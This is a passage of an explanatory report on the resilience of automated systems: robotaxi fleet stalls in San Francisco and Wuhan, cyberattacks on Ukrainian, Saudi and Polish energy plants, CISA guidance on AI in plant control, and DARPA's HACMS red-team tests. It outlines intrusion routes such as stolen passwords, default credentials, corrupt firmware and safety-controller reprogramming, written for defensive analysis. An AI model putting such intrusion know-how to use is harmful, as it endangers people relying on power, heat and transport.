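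People had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

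Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. Waymo instead blamed the backlog and repeated this explanation to state regulators in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had similarly told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

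The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from Waymo. The company said it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but refused to give the ratio of assistants to cars or say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Many human drivers were also at junctions where the traffic lights were out, so it is unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused.

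### Wuhan: three accounts of one evening

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at about 9 p.m. Their preliminary finding was that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The police reported no injuries. Some passengers got out by themselves, but others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

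Baidu gave no explanation. The next day, its customer service confirmed only that Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service, had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) noted that, as of July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details. In September, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the small Chinese outlet FintecDaily, reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or details of its repairs.

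The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 gives a more specific account in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The article states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions, which may not have injured anyone.

FintecDaily reports that a customer-service agent told a stranded passenger that evening about a network fault, which fits the claim about the lost connection. But the agent may not have known the real cause, and a faulty update or an expired security certificate could also stop many cars within minutes. Until somebody publishes an investigation, the lost connection is a reasonable guess, and outsiders cannot completely rule out sabotage.

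The event also affected Baidu's competitors. In April, China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new trials or enter new cities, although Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Officials completed an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some cities were issuing licences again by late July.

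Apollo Go returned to Wuhan after about four months. In early August, customers could book cars in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), but those in Caidian, one of the three, often waited a long time without getting a car. FintecDaily describes the restart as a cautious trial on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre.

### When stopping is safe

A driverless taxi that cannot continue should enter a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 car may rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 car must reach this condition by itself. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum safety requirement for this condition. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

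When a single car's software can't handle a situation, stopping is usually a good choice. Once the car is stationary, its software can do little further harm, and other drivers can go round it until a crew arrives. The risk is small at the kerb of a quiet street, but even a single car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road is in danger of being hit from behind.

When hundreds of cars stop, the conditions that make a single stop safe no longer hold. Drivers who turn into the next street to avoid one stalled car may find another there. An ambulance has fewer ways through, and the crews sent to remove the cars get stuck in the same traffic. There are also too few crews. If each needs half an hour per car, ten crews can clear 63 cars in a little over three hours but would need 40 hours for 800.

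The simple formula for loss, L = h × N × T, underestimates the damage here. With stalled cars, the harm per machine (h) and the duration (T) both rise with the number of machines (N), so doubling the number of cars can more than double the loss.

### Three cars a week, or 4,000 in one day

The stoppages in San Francisco were a common-cause failure with more than one shared cause. Every Waymo car had the same cautious rule about dark traffic signals, hundreds of them met such signals during the blackout, and they all relied on the same staff for guidance.

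Take a fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the number that Waymo recalled in May 2026 after a car drove into a flooded road, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Suppose each car has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping on a given day. If the faults are independent, the fleet has an average of

4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 stops a day,

or about three a week. A small recovery crew can handle that. Ten or more cars would stop on the same day only about once in 136 million years.

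If each car is just as likely to stop but the cause is a fault they all share, the fleet still averages 0.4 stops a day. But all 4,000 cars stop together, about once every 27 years, and the recovery crew is then far too small.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. If the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each car's chance of stopping, the whole fleet stops about once in 274 years. That seems far too optimistic, since the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages happened 101 days apart.

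### How many stalled cars block Manhattan?

Vivek and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many stalled cars it would take to paralyse a city. They assumed that hackers disable many internet-connected cars at once, at random places. They first simulated individual cars on a multi-lane road to see when stalled cars block it. From this they derived a formula for the probability that a road is blocked and applied it to Manhattan's street network.

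The calculation uses percolation theory, which physicists developed to study questions such as whether water can find a way through porous rock. A simplified version shows why the number of lanes matters. Divide each lane of a street into m places, each long enough for one car, and let p be the chance that a place holds a stalled car. The street is closed if, at some point along it, all n lanes are blocked side by side. The probability of this is

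P = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

For a block about 100 metres long, m is 13. If one place in ten holds a stalled car, a single-lane street is closed 75 per cent of the time, a two-lane street 12 per cent and a three-lane street 1 per cent. The real figures would be higher because drivers need room to weave between lanes, so stalled cars can close a road without being exactly side by side.

As more streets close, drivers at first need only longer detours. Beyond a certain point, the city splits into areas with no open route between them. On a very large square grid where streets close independently, this happens when half of them are closed.

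For Manhattan, Vivek and colleagues put the threshold at about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane. That is a tenth of the number that would fit, and about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in moderate traffic. A smaller share is enough at rush hour, when there are more cars. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) gives 20 per cent for a complete freeze, and 10 per cent for enough congestion to block emergency vehicles. The researchers call their estimate an upper bound, so fewer cars might be enough.

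Waymo's fleet was far below this threshold. If the blackout area had 500 kilometres of two-lane street (a rough guess) and all 800 cars had stalled at once, there would have been 0.8 cars per kilometre of lane, about a sixteenth of the Manhattan figure. The cars still delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews. One likely reason is that they stopped at junctions, where a single car can obstruct two streets, rather than at random places. The model is therefore a better guide to when a whole city reaches gridlock than to when people start to be harmed.

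An intruder could also strand private cars with an internet connection, which count towards the 20 per cent too and are far more numerous than robotaxis. Robotaxi fleets may also grow quickly. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

### Letting the cars decide

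Waymo's main remedy is to make its cars less dependent on remote staff. Chinmay Jain, one of its product directors, told the San Francisco hearing that Waymo can now notify the fleet of a regional outage, so that the cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights without contacting anyone. This prevents the surge in requests but removes a human check that Waymo once considered necessary, so the benefit depends on how often the cars misjudge these junctions.

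The notice still has to reach the cars, and a long blackout can drain the backup batteries of mobile phone masts. The cars would then have to detect the outage themselves from several dark traffic lights in a row. A channel that changes every car's behaviour at once would also be valuable to an intruder, like the update servers in the carmaker's system that Kaspersky audited.

If a lost connection did stop the Wuhan taxis, better local control would have helped there too. China's draft safety standard would require a car to cope by itself when communications or remote assistance fail. To do that, the car needs enough computing power and map data on board to leave the traffic lane and find a safe place to stop. That is feasible for one car, but hundreds in a traffic jam might not all find room at the kerb.

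### Releasing updates in stages

A software update can directly cause a common-cause failure. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all of its customers at the same time, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

An operator can limit this danger by installing an update on a few cars and watching them before updating the rest. Suppose an operator of 4,000 cars runs the update on 40 of them for a week, then on 400 for another week. If the update stops every car on the first day, 40 cars stop and the other 3,960 keep running. A fault that stops a car once in 1,000 days of driving is harder to catch, with a 24 per cent chance of appearing in the first week and a 94 per cent chance in the second.

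Staging would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco. Even if a large blackout had happened during the trial, 40 cars would not have produced enough requests to overload the staff. Staging can also miss an attack, because an attacker who knows of a dormant flaw can wait until every car has it. Staging also delays repairs. If the update closes a security hole that criminals already know about, the two-week trial leaves at least 90 per cent of the fleet exposed for those two weeks.

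### Variety and its price

A more thorough remedy is to run different software on different cars, so that one flaw cannot stop them all. The table shows this for the fleet of 4,000, with the same 1-in-10,000 daily chance for each car.

| | Cars stopped each time | How often | Average stops a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent faults | usually 1 | about three times a week | 0.4 |
| One program, one shared fault | 4,000 | once in 27 years | 0.4 |
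| Four programs, each with its own shared fault | 1,000 | once in 7 years | 0.4 |

Variety replaces a rare catastrophe with smaller, more frequent failures. It does not reduce the average number of stalled cars, but it is worthwhile if the city can cope with 1,000 stalled cars at once but not with 4,000.

That assumes the four programs fail independently, which is doubtful. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, programmers at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Four driving programs could all be too cautious at dark junctions, and all four would need electricity and a mobile network.

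Variety is also expensive. If one driving program needs 100 million miles of testing, four need 400 million. An operator who can pay for only 100 million miles would have to give each program a quarter of the testing, and each might then be less safe on ordinary days. Engineers must also find and repair the flaws in all four programs. An attacker who needs to stop only some of the cars has four sets of flaws to choose from.

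Separate networks are a cheaper way to divide a fleet. Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting connected cars among 20 networks, so that an intruder who gets into one reaches only 5 per cent of the cars, below the 10 per cent that would hold up emergency vehicles at rush hour. But if the networks run the same software, the intruder can repeat the attack on each in turn, so splitting them mainly gives the defenders more time.

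### Spare staff and early pauses

San Francisco's politicians wanted Waymo to have more remote assistants and to be able to add many more in an emergency. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, 13 assistants would be busy. If a blackout raised the rate to one request per car every ten minutes, 160 would be busy. The company would have to pay nearly 150 more people to stand by, or train employees with other jobs to step in. Remote assistants also can't help if the connection fails. At the hearing, Waymo discussed sending workers from companies such as DoorDash, the delivery service, to stalled cars.

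Operators can also reduce the demand for help by taking cars off the road early. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo said it had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

By November 2026, Waymo had become quicker to pause service, but its cars were still getting stuck. On 18 November, several cars blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco before the company suspended service there. The day before, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state. On 23 November, it stopped its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports.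 Waymo had been discussing the forecast with the city for several days, but it would not get such a warning before an earthquake or a cyberattack.

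## Power grids and plants under attack: what was restored by hand

Unlike a taxi company, which can suspend its service when its cars get into trouble, an electricity company can't leave a city without power until its software works again. Between 2015 and 2025, attackers disrupted operational technology in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland. None of them attacked an AI controller, but they gained the kind of access that someone attacking an AI-run plant would want, so the outcomes help show what surviving such an attack requires.

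### Ukraine: the operators' own screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect substations to the grid. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, traces the break-in to emails with infected Word and Excel files sent more than six months earlier. The attackers stole passwords from the companies' office networks and used them to log in to the control systems through remote-access connections that apparently did not require a second proof of identity.

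On the day of the attack, the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the staff out and opened the breakers with the companies' own control software. At least 27 substations went offline, and probably more, since one company, Kyivoblenergo, reported losing 30 by itself. SANS and E-ISAC note that automation had made the three companies attractive targets because it let someone open breakers at many substations remotely.

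The attackers also tried to prolong the outage. They wiped computers and loaded corrupt firmware onto the converters that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. At one or more companies, the attackers set the backup power supplies to cut out, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

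The breakers still worked, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. At Kyivoblenergo the outage lasted about three hours. If all 225,000 customers had been without power for that long, the total would be 675,000 customer-hours. A week's wait for new converters would have made it 37.8 million, 56 times as much. Two months later, customers had electricity, but the companies were still operating under constraints.

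Attackers struck again shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 and disconnected a substation belonging to the national grid operator, Ukrenergo. According to Slowik (2018), the company switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes. That was faster than in 2015, but Ukrenergo had only one substation to restore.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system

Operators can restore electricity by closing breakers by hand, but they can't undo an explosion at a chemical plant. Chemical plants therefore have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts down the process when it detects unsafe conditions, much like a runtime monitor. In 2017, attackers targeted these controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton.

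Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the hackers took remote control of a workstation for the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and tried to reprogram the controllers. Galina Antova of the security firm Claroty warned that hackers could make a safety system indicate that everything was fine while they damaged the plant.

On the evening of 4 August, six of the controllers tripped and the plant shut down, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the safety system stopped the process when a check of its code failed, and that investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown.

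Accounts differ on how much credit the safety system deserves. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says that it worked as intended. In Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, Schneider's Andrew Kling blames a bug in the malware: "The attackers messed up, which caused the system to fail". Both can be true, because the controllers stopped safely when their code failed the check, but the code failed only because the attackers had made a mistake. More careful attackers might have kept their malware on the controllers until they wanted to use it. The case therefore supports fail-safe design but is weak evidence that the plant would have caught a competent intruder.

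The plant had already missed one chance to catch the intruders. Darknet Diaries describes a similar malfunction in June 2017, after which the manufacturer examined the controller and found nothing wrong. The plant restarted, and the intruders went undetected for another two months.

The safety controllers were separate machines, but the attackers could reach them over the network. A physical key switch on the controllers could block new programs, but Schneider later reported that it had been in the position that allowed them. Suppose a plant's ordinary controls fail dangerously once in ten years, and its safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If an intruder who can disable both gets in every 50 years, accidents become about 200 times as frequent. A safety system is truly separate only if it accepts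 no new instructions over any connection that an intruder in the main control system can reach.

### Poland: thirty farms and two heating plants

The most recent attacks came during snowstorms on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. In July 2026 the wider attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

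The farms connect to the grid through substations that usually have no staff on site. The substations' firewalls were accessible from the internet with just a password, and many devices behind them still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers loaded corrupt firmware that made controllers restart endlessly, deleted system files from others, and gave communication devices unreachable addresses to slow down repairs. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

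That was partly the attackers' choice or oversight, because CERT Polska judged that they had enough access to put generation at risk. The grid had a larger margin of safety than the farms and would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

Where an operator's computer had its own password, the attackers failed to get in and did not damage it. Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, a protection the Jeep's CAN chip lacked, but nobody had turned this feature on. Even if it had been on, a flaw in it could have let the attackers bypass it.

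At the large heating plant, intruders had been active since at least the spring. On 29 December they launched a wiper, malware that destroys data, on more than 100 computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper. The attackers altered it and tried again the same day, but failed. An AI model had probably written part of a different wiper, which they used on the manufacturer. The Record quotes a senior minister saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That may be an exaggeration, because it is unclear whether wiping the plant's computers would have stopped its boilers or generators.

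The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm's firewall to the farm's mobile router, which gave them access to a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with its sites. The network was misconfigured to let any device on it contact any other, much as Sprint's network did in the Jeep attack. One of those devices was a heating-plant controller with a default password.

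At about 7 a.m., the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. The attackers had stopped the controllers and locked them with a new password. About half an hour later, the staff began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and reloading saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

The staff did all this without knowing they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, and they assumed a contractor had made a mistake. The intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the controllers again. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, which made the investigation harder, but restoring the plant first was reasonable in freezing weather. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what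 had happened.

### What the survivors had

The table sets out how each target did on the three parts of survivability.

| Target | Resistance | Recognition | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian companies, 2015 | Attackers reached the breakers | Intruders unnoticed for months | Crews restored power by hand within hours |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Attackers reached the safety controllers | Missed in June, found after the August shutdown | Plant stopped safely but lost production |
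| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Failed, except where passwords differed | Damage revealed the attack | Generation continued, but remote control needed repair |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Intruders got in, but security software stopped the wiper | Decoy files raised the alarm | Heat supply continued |
| Small Polish heating plant, 2025 | Attackers stopped the turbine | Mistaken for a contractor's error | Staff reloaded saved programs |

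Intruders got into every one of these networks, usually long before they did any damage. The outcome then depended most on whether the equipment could run, or at least stop safely, without the computers the intruders had taken over. In Ukraine that required breakers with manual controls and enough people who knew how to use them, and in Poland it required staff who could rebuild a controller from a saved copy.

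SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and preparing to run the system by hand, because a fast attack on several sites leaves little time to look up the procedure. They also suggest limiting each workstation to part of the network, so that an intruder who takes over the eastern district's workstation, for example, could open only that district's breakers.

Operators also need spare equipment, but the rate of ordinary breakdowns doesn't show how much they would need after an attack. Suppose a company has 30 converters that each last 15 years on average. About two fail each year, so three spares seem enough. If an attacker ruins all 30 at once, the company is 27 short. SANS and E-ISAC therefore suggest arranging help from other companies and suppliers, and preparing to run parts of the network as separate islands that crews can restore one at a time.

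These cases may make manual recovery look easier than it would be after a worse attack, because the attackers mainly damaged electronics and data and left the heavy machinery intact. Nobody can restore a burnt-out transformer by hand, and a large replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

### Handing the process to AI

Twenty-six days before the Polish attacks, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published guidance for companies that want to use AI in such plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes mostly advisory uses, such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance. But it reports that some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state.

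Some companies have let AI control equipment directly. In 2018, Google reported that AI was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, and that operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. In 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR reported that AI had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional automation had not been able to handle this task, so operators had been adjusting the valves themselves. If an attack disables that AI, the plant can't fall back on conventional automation and needs operators who still know how to control the column.

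CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar concern in 1983, arguing that automation leaves people the hardest job, taking over when something goes wrong, but removes the daily practice that would prepare them for it. Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In a simulator study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments without the automation.

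If the same is true of plant operators, they will probably remember how to open a valve but may misjudge when to open it. Closing a breaker on a dispatcher's instructions is more like knowing how to open the valve, so the quick recovery in Ukraine is weak evidence that operators could take over a chemical process that AI had been running for years. Regular practice would help, but each exercise reduces the savings that the AI was meant to provide.

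AI can also leave operators less time to respond. Suppose a tank holds 100 cubic metres and gains one cubic metre a minute when its controls fail. If operators normally keep it at 70 cubic metres, they have half an hour before it overflows. An AI program that keeps it at 97 to use more of its capacity leaves them three minutes. The program may keep the level steadier than any person could, and the plant earns more on ordinary days. The lost time matters only when the program stops working or someone else controls it.

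Recovery by hand also takes longer with fewer staff. If a company must visit 30 substations and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, ten crews finish in two hours and two crews in ten. A company that no longer needs many people on ordinary days will be tempted to keep only two crews. The substations at the Polish farms were already unstaffed, which did little harm because the grid could do without the farms. A lack of staff would do more harm at a heating plant that serves 50,000 people in winter, because they can't go without heat.

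AI might make up for some of this by detecting intruders earlier. The attackers in Ukraine had months of access before they did anything visible, and those at the small Polish plant spent about a week exploring its network. Software that learns normal traffic patterns might have noticed them. But such software also raises false alarms, and CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a detector checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get ten false alarms a day. With one real attack every ten years, that is about 36,500 false alarms for each real one, and a busy operator who has learned to ignore the false alarms may ignore the real one too.

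### What to fall back on

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Their strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, without a permanent connection back in. An intruder can't directly move a valve through a program that only receives data and advises staff, although false advice could still mislead the operators.

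According to the guidance, keeping a person in the loop also keeps staff in practice for emergencies, but that depends on what they do. Someone who approves 200 sensible recommendations in a row may learn little about running the plant without them. The agencies advise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what workers can see and hear. This is more promising because it exercises the judgement staff would need in an emergency. It would also have helped against malware like Triton, which could have made the instruments show normal readings.

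The guidance also calls for a fail-safe mechanism that returns an AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. Either may be enough if the AI has only become inaccurate. The choice matters much more after a cyberattack, because conventional automation may be unavailable too, as it was in Ukraine and Poland, where attackers disabled conventional controllers and communication equipment. Manual control avoids this problem if operators can move the valves and breakers without the disabled equipment.

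The advice is voluntary, so each company decides how much manual capacity to pay for. To test that decision, a plant could disconnect the AI and the network for a shift, with engineers standing by, and see whether the staff on duty can keep essential services running. A simulator would be less risky but wouldn't reveal a seized valve or a missing spare part.

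## A helicopter built to resist its attackers: the HACMS programme

Ukraine's power companies could send crews to close breakers by hand, but no repair crew can reach a helicopter in flight. If an intruder takes over one of its computers, the rest of the aircraft has to keep flying without that computer. Between 2012 and 2017, under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the American military's research agency, DARPA, paid engineers to build aircraft that could do this and hired a red team to break into them.

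### An hour to break in

The engineers worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team received the design documents and all the source code but had no physical access to the aircraft. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many machines at once.

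Both aircraft were easy to attack at first. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the Little Bird was immune to cyberattack. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team compromised it within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

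The engineers rebuilt the software in three phases of 18 months each, and the red team attacked again after every phase.

| Test | What the red team had | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original aircraft | Documents and source code | Took over both aircraft |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, phase 1 | The same, for six weeks | Could not break in |
| Both aircraft, phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the compartment that ran the camera software | Could not leave the compartment or disrupt the flight |
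| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick on board | Compromised some subsystems, but not the safe operation of the aircraft |

In the second phase, the engineers assumed that an intruder had already succeeded and handed the red team administrator rights on part of the aircraft's computer. During one quadcopter flight, the red team completely destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft flew on normally. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the software underneath, describes the flight in February 2017. The Little Bird flew its course autonomously around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. (DARPA mentions two test pilots on board.)

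These results are impressive, but they come from people who built, tested or paid for the software. The engineers published the quadcopter's code, and Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the developers, announced that visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference had failed to break into it in August 2021, though a few days at a conference is a weaker test than six weeks with the source code.

The red team also had to leave out some attacks, such as jamming the radio. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may order anything, including a crash, so the new software would not stop somebody who had stolen an operator's identity. An operator who opened an infected file, as the robot administrator did with the brochure, would have been just as dangerous here.

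### What a proof covers

On both aircraft, the mission computers, which communicate with the ground, ran on the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that must have full control of the processor. It controls which parts of the memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. An attacker who can subvert it can bypass every other protection on that computer.

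Engineers usually look for errors by testing, which can cover only a tiny share of possible cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would take 585 years to get through them. Formal verification covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers without trying any.

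The proof needs a specification to compare the code with. For seL4, this is a precise description of how the kernel must respond to every request. For example, a program may send a message over a channel only if it holds a permission for that channel. The developers proved that

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows,

which means that the code never does anything the specification rules out. This excludes whole families of errors that intruders exploit, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory.

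They then proved that the kernel keeps programs apart. Under a suitable configuration, no program can change another's data without permission, or gain more authority than its designers gave it. An attacker can send the kernel too many different sequences of requests to examine one by one. The proof can cover them all by showing that the limits hold when the system starts, and that they still hold after any request if they held before it.

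A computer program checks every step of the proof. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 480,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years, the proof 11 and better proof tools nine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years and thinks it could do the work again in less than ten.

Verifying the 87,000 lines of code on the Little Bird's old mission computer at seL4's original rate would have required more than four million lines of proof and nearly a century of one person's work. The engineers therefore reserved the most thorough proofs for the kernel. They rewrote other critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that is designed to prevent memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing. The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system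 because its hardware required one. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof may cover only part of a program, and it rests on assumptions that can be wrong. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), came with a proof that its translations were correct. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in its description of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the verified core turned up none of the errors he had found in every other compiler.

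The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, some low-level code, such as the part that starts the kernel, may also contain faults, although the developers have reviewed it by hand.

Timing leaks are another gap. Programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has used, and sometimes reconstruct a secret key. The kernel's developers can't always prevent this in software, because some processors have no command for clearing all the hardware that programs share. Sison (2026) cites tests that found this problem on platforms from the two main processor families, one x86 and two Arm. A leak doesn't directly give an intruder control of the helicopter, but an intruder who learned the key that authenticates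 the operator's commands could forge them.

The proofs also don't cover every version of the kernel. In 2024, seL4's developers had verified 18 of 32 configurations and were still working on verification for multicore processors. Heiser (2026) expected the proof that programs can't read each other's data on 64-bit Arm chips by mid-year. The company Proofcraft has finished that proof, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

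Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified. A proof shows only that the code matches the specification, which may not describe what people wanted. For example, if an engineer mistakenly gives the camera software permission to write to the flight controls, the kernel will allow it, as the specification requires.

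### How separation confines an intruder

Boeing's engineers converted the Little Bird in stages. They first ran the old mission software unchanged inside a single compartment on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several compartments with limited communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the parts that handled communication, encryption and mission planning to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a compartment running ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws.

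An intruder with full control of the camera's Linux compartment still can't write to the mission planner's memory, because the compartment doesn't have permission. The intruder can't send orders directly to the flight computer either, because the compartment has no link to it. The only way to reach the rest of the system is to pass false camera data to the mission planner, which checks the data before using it.

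On the Little Bird, a compromised compartment has no permission to alter the software that guards the flight computer, whereas the Jeep's entertainment unit could replace the software on the chip meant to separate that unit from the brakes.

This method suits dangers that engineers can prevent by controlling which parts communicate. It worked well for the Little Bird because the helicopter could fly safely without its camera. A driverless car usually can't drive without its cameras, so isolating them would bring it to a stop. The driving program needs its link to the cameras, and false pictures can reach it through that link.

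### No specification for "see the pedestrian"

Engineers could still run a car's learned vision model on seL4. The kernel would prevent an intruder in the entertainment system from altering the model's parameters, but it would not stop attacks that use altered signs or false laser echoes. To prove that those attacks would fail, engineers would need a specification of the model itself.

A formal specification for a model that detects pedestrians would have to define which sets of pixel values show a pedestrian, because pixel values are the model's only input. The rule "report a pedestrian whenever there is one within 50 metres" describes the street instead. The definition would have to include a pedestrian in a carnival costume, or one half hidden behind a van in the rain. The number of possible colour pictures 224 pixels square has more than 360,000 digits. Engineers train models on examples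 because nobody knows how to write a definition that a programmer could turn into ordinary code.

Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. A microkernel is hard to specify too, but its developers can decide what counts as correct, whereas a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians whose appearance its developers don't control.

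### How large a network can be verified

Some learned models do have inputs that allow a useful specification. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks. They tried it on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which consists of 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Each network receives only five numbers, which describe the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, so the team could write real safety requirements. One was that the network must advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

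Even 300 neurons make such a proof difficult. Each neuron in these networks is either active or switched off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For any one combination, the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. The difficulty is ruling out most of the combinations in large groups, without checking each one.

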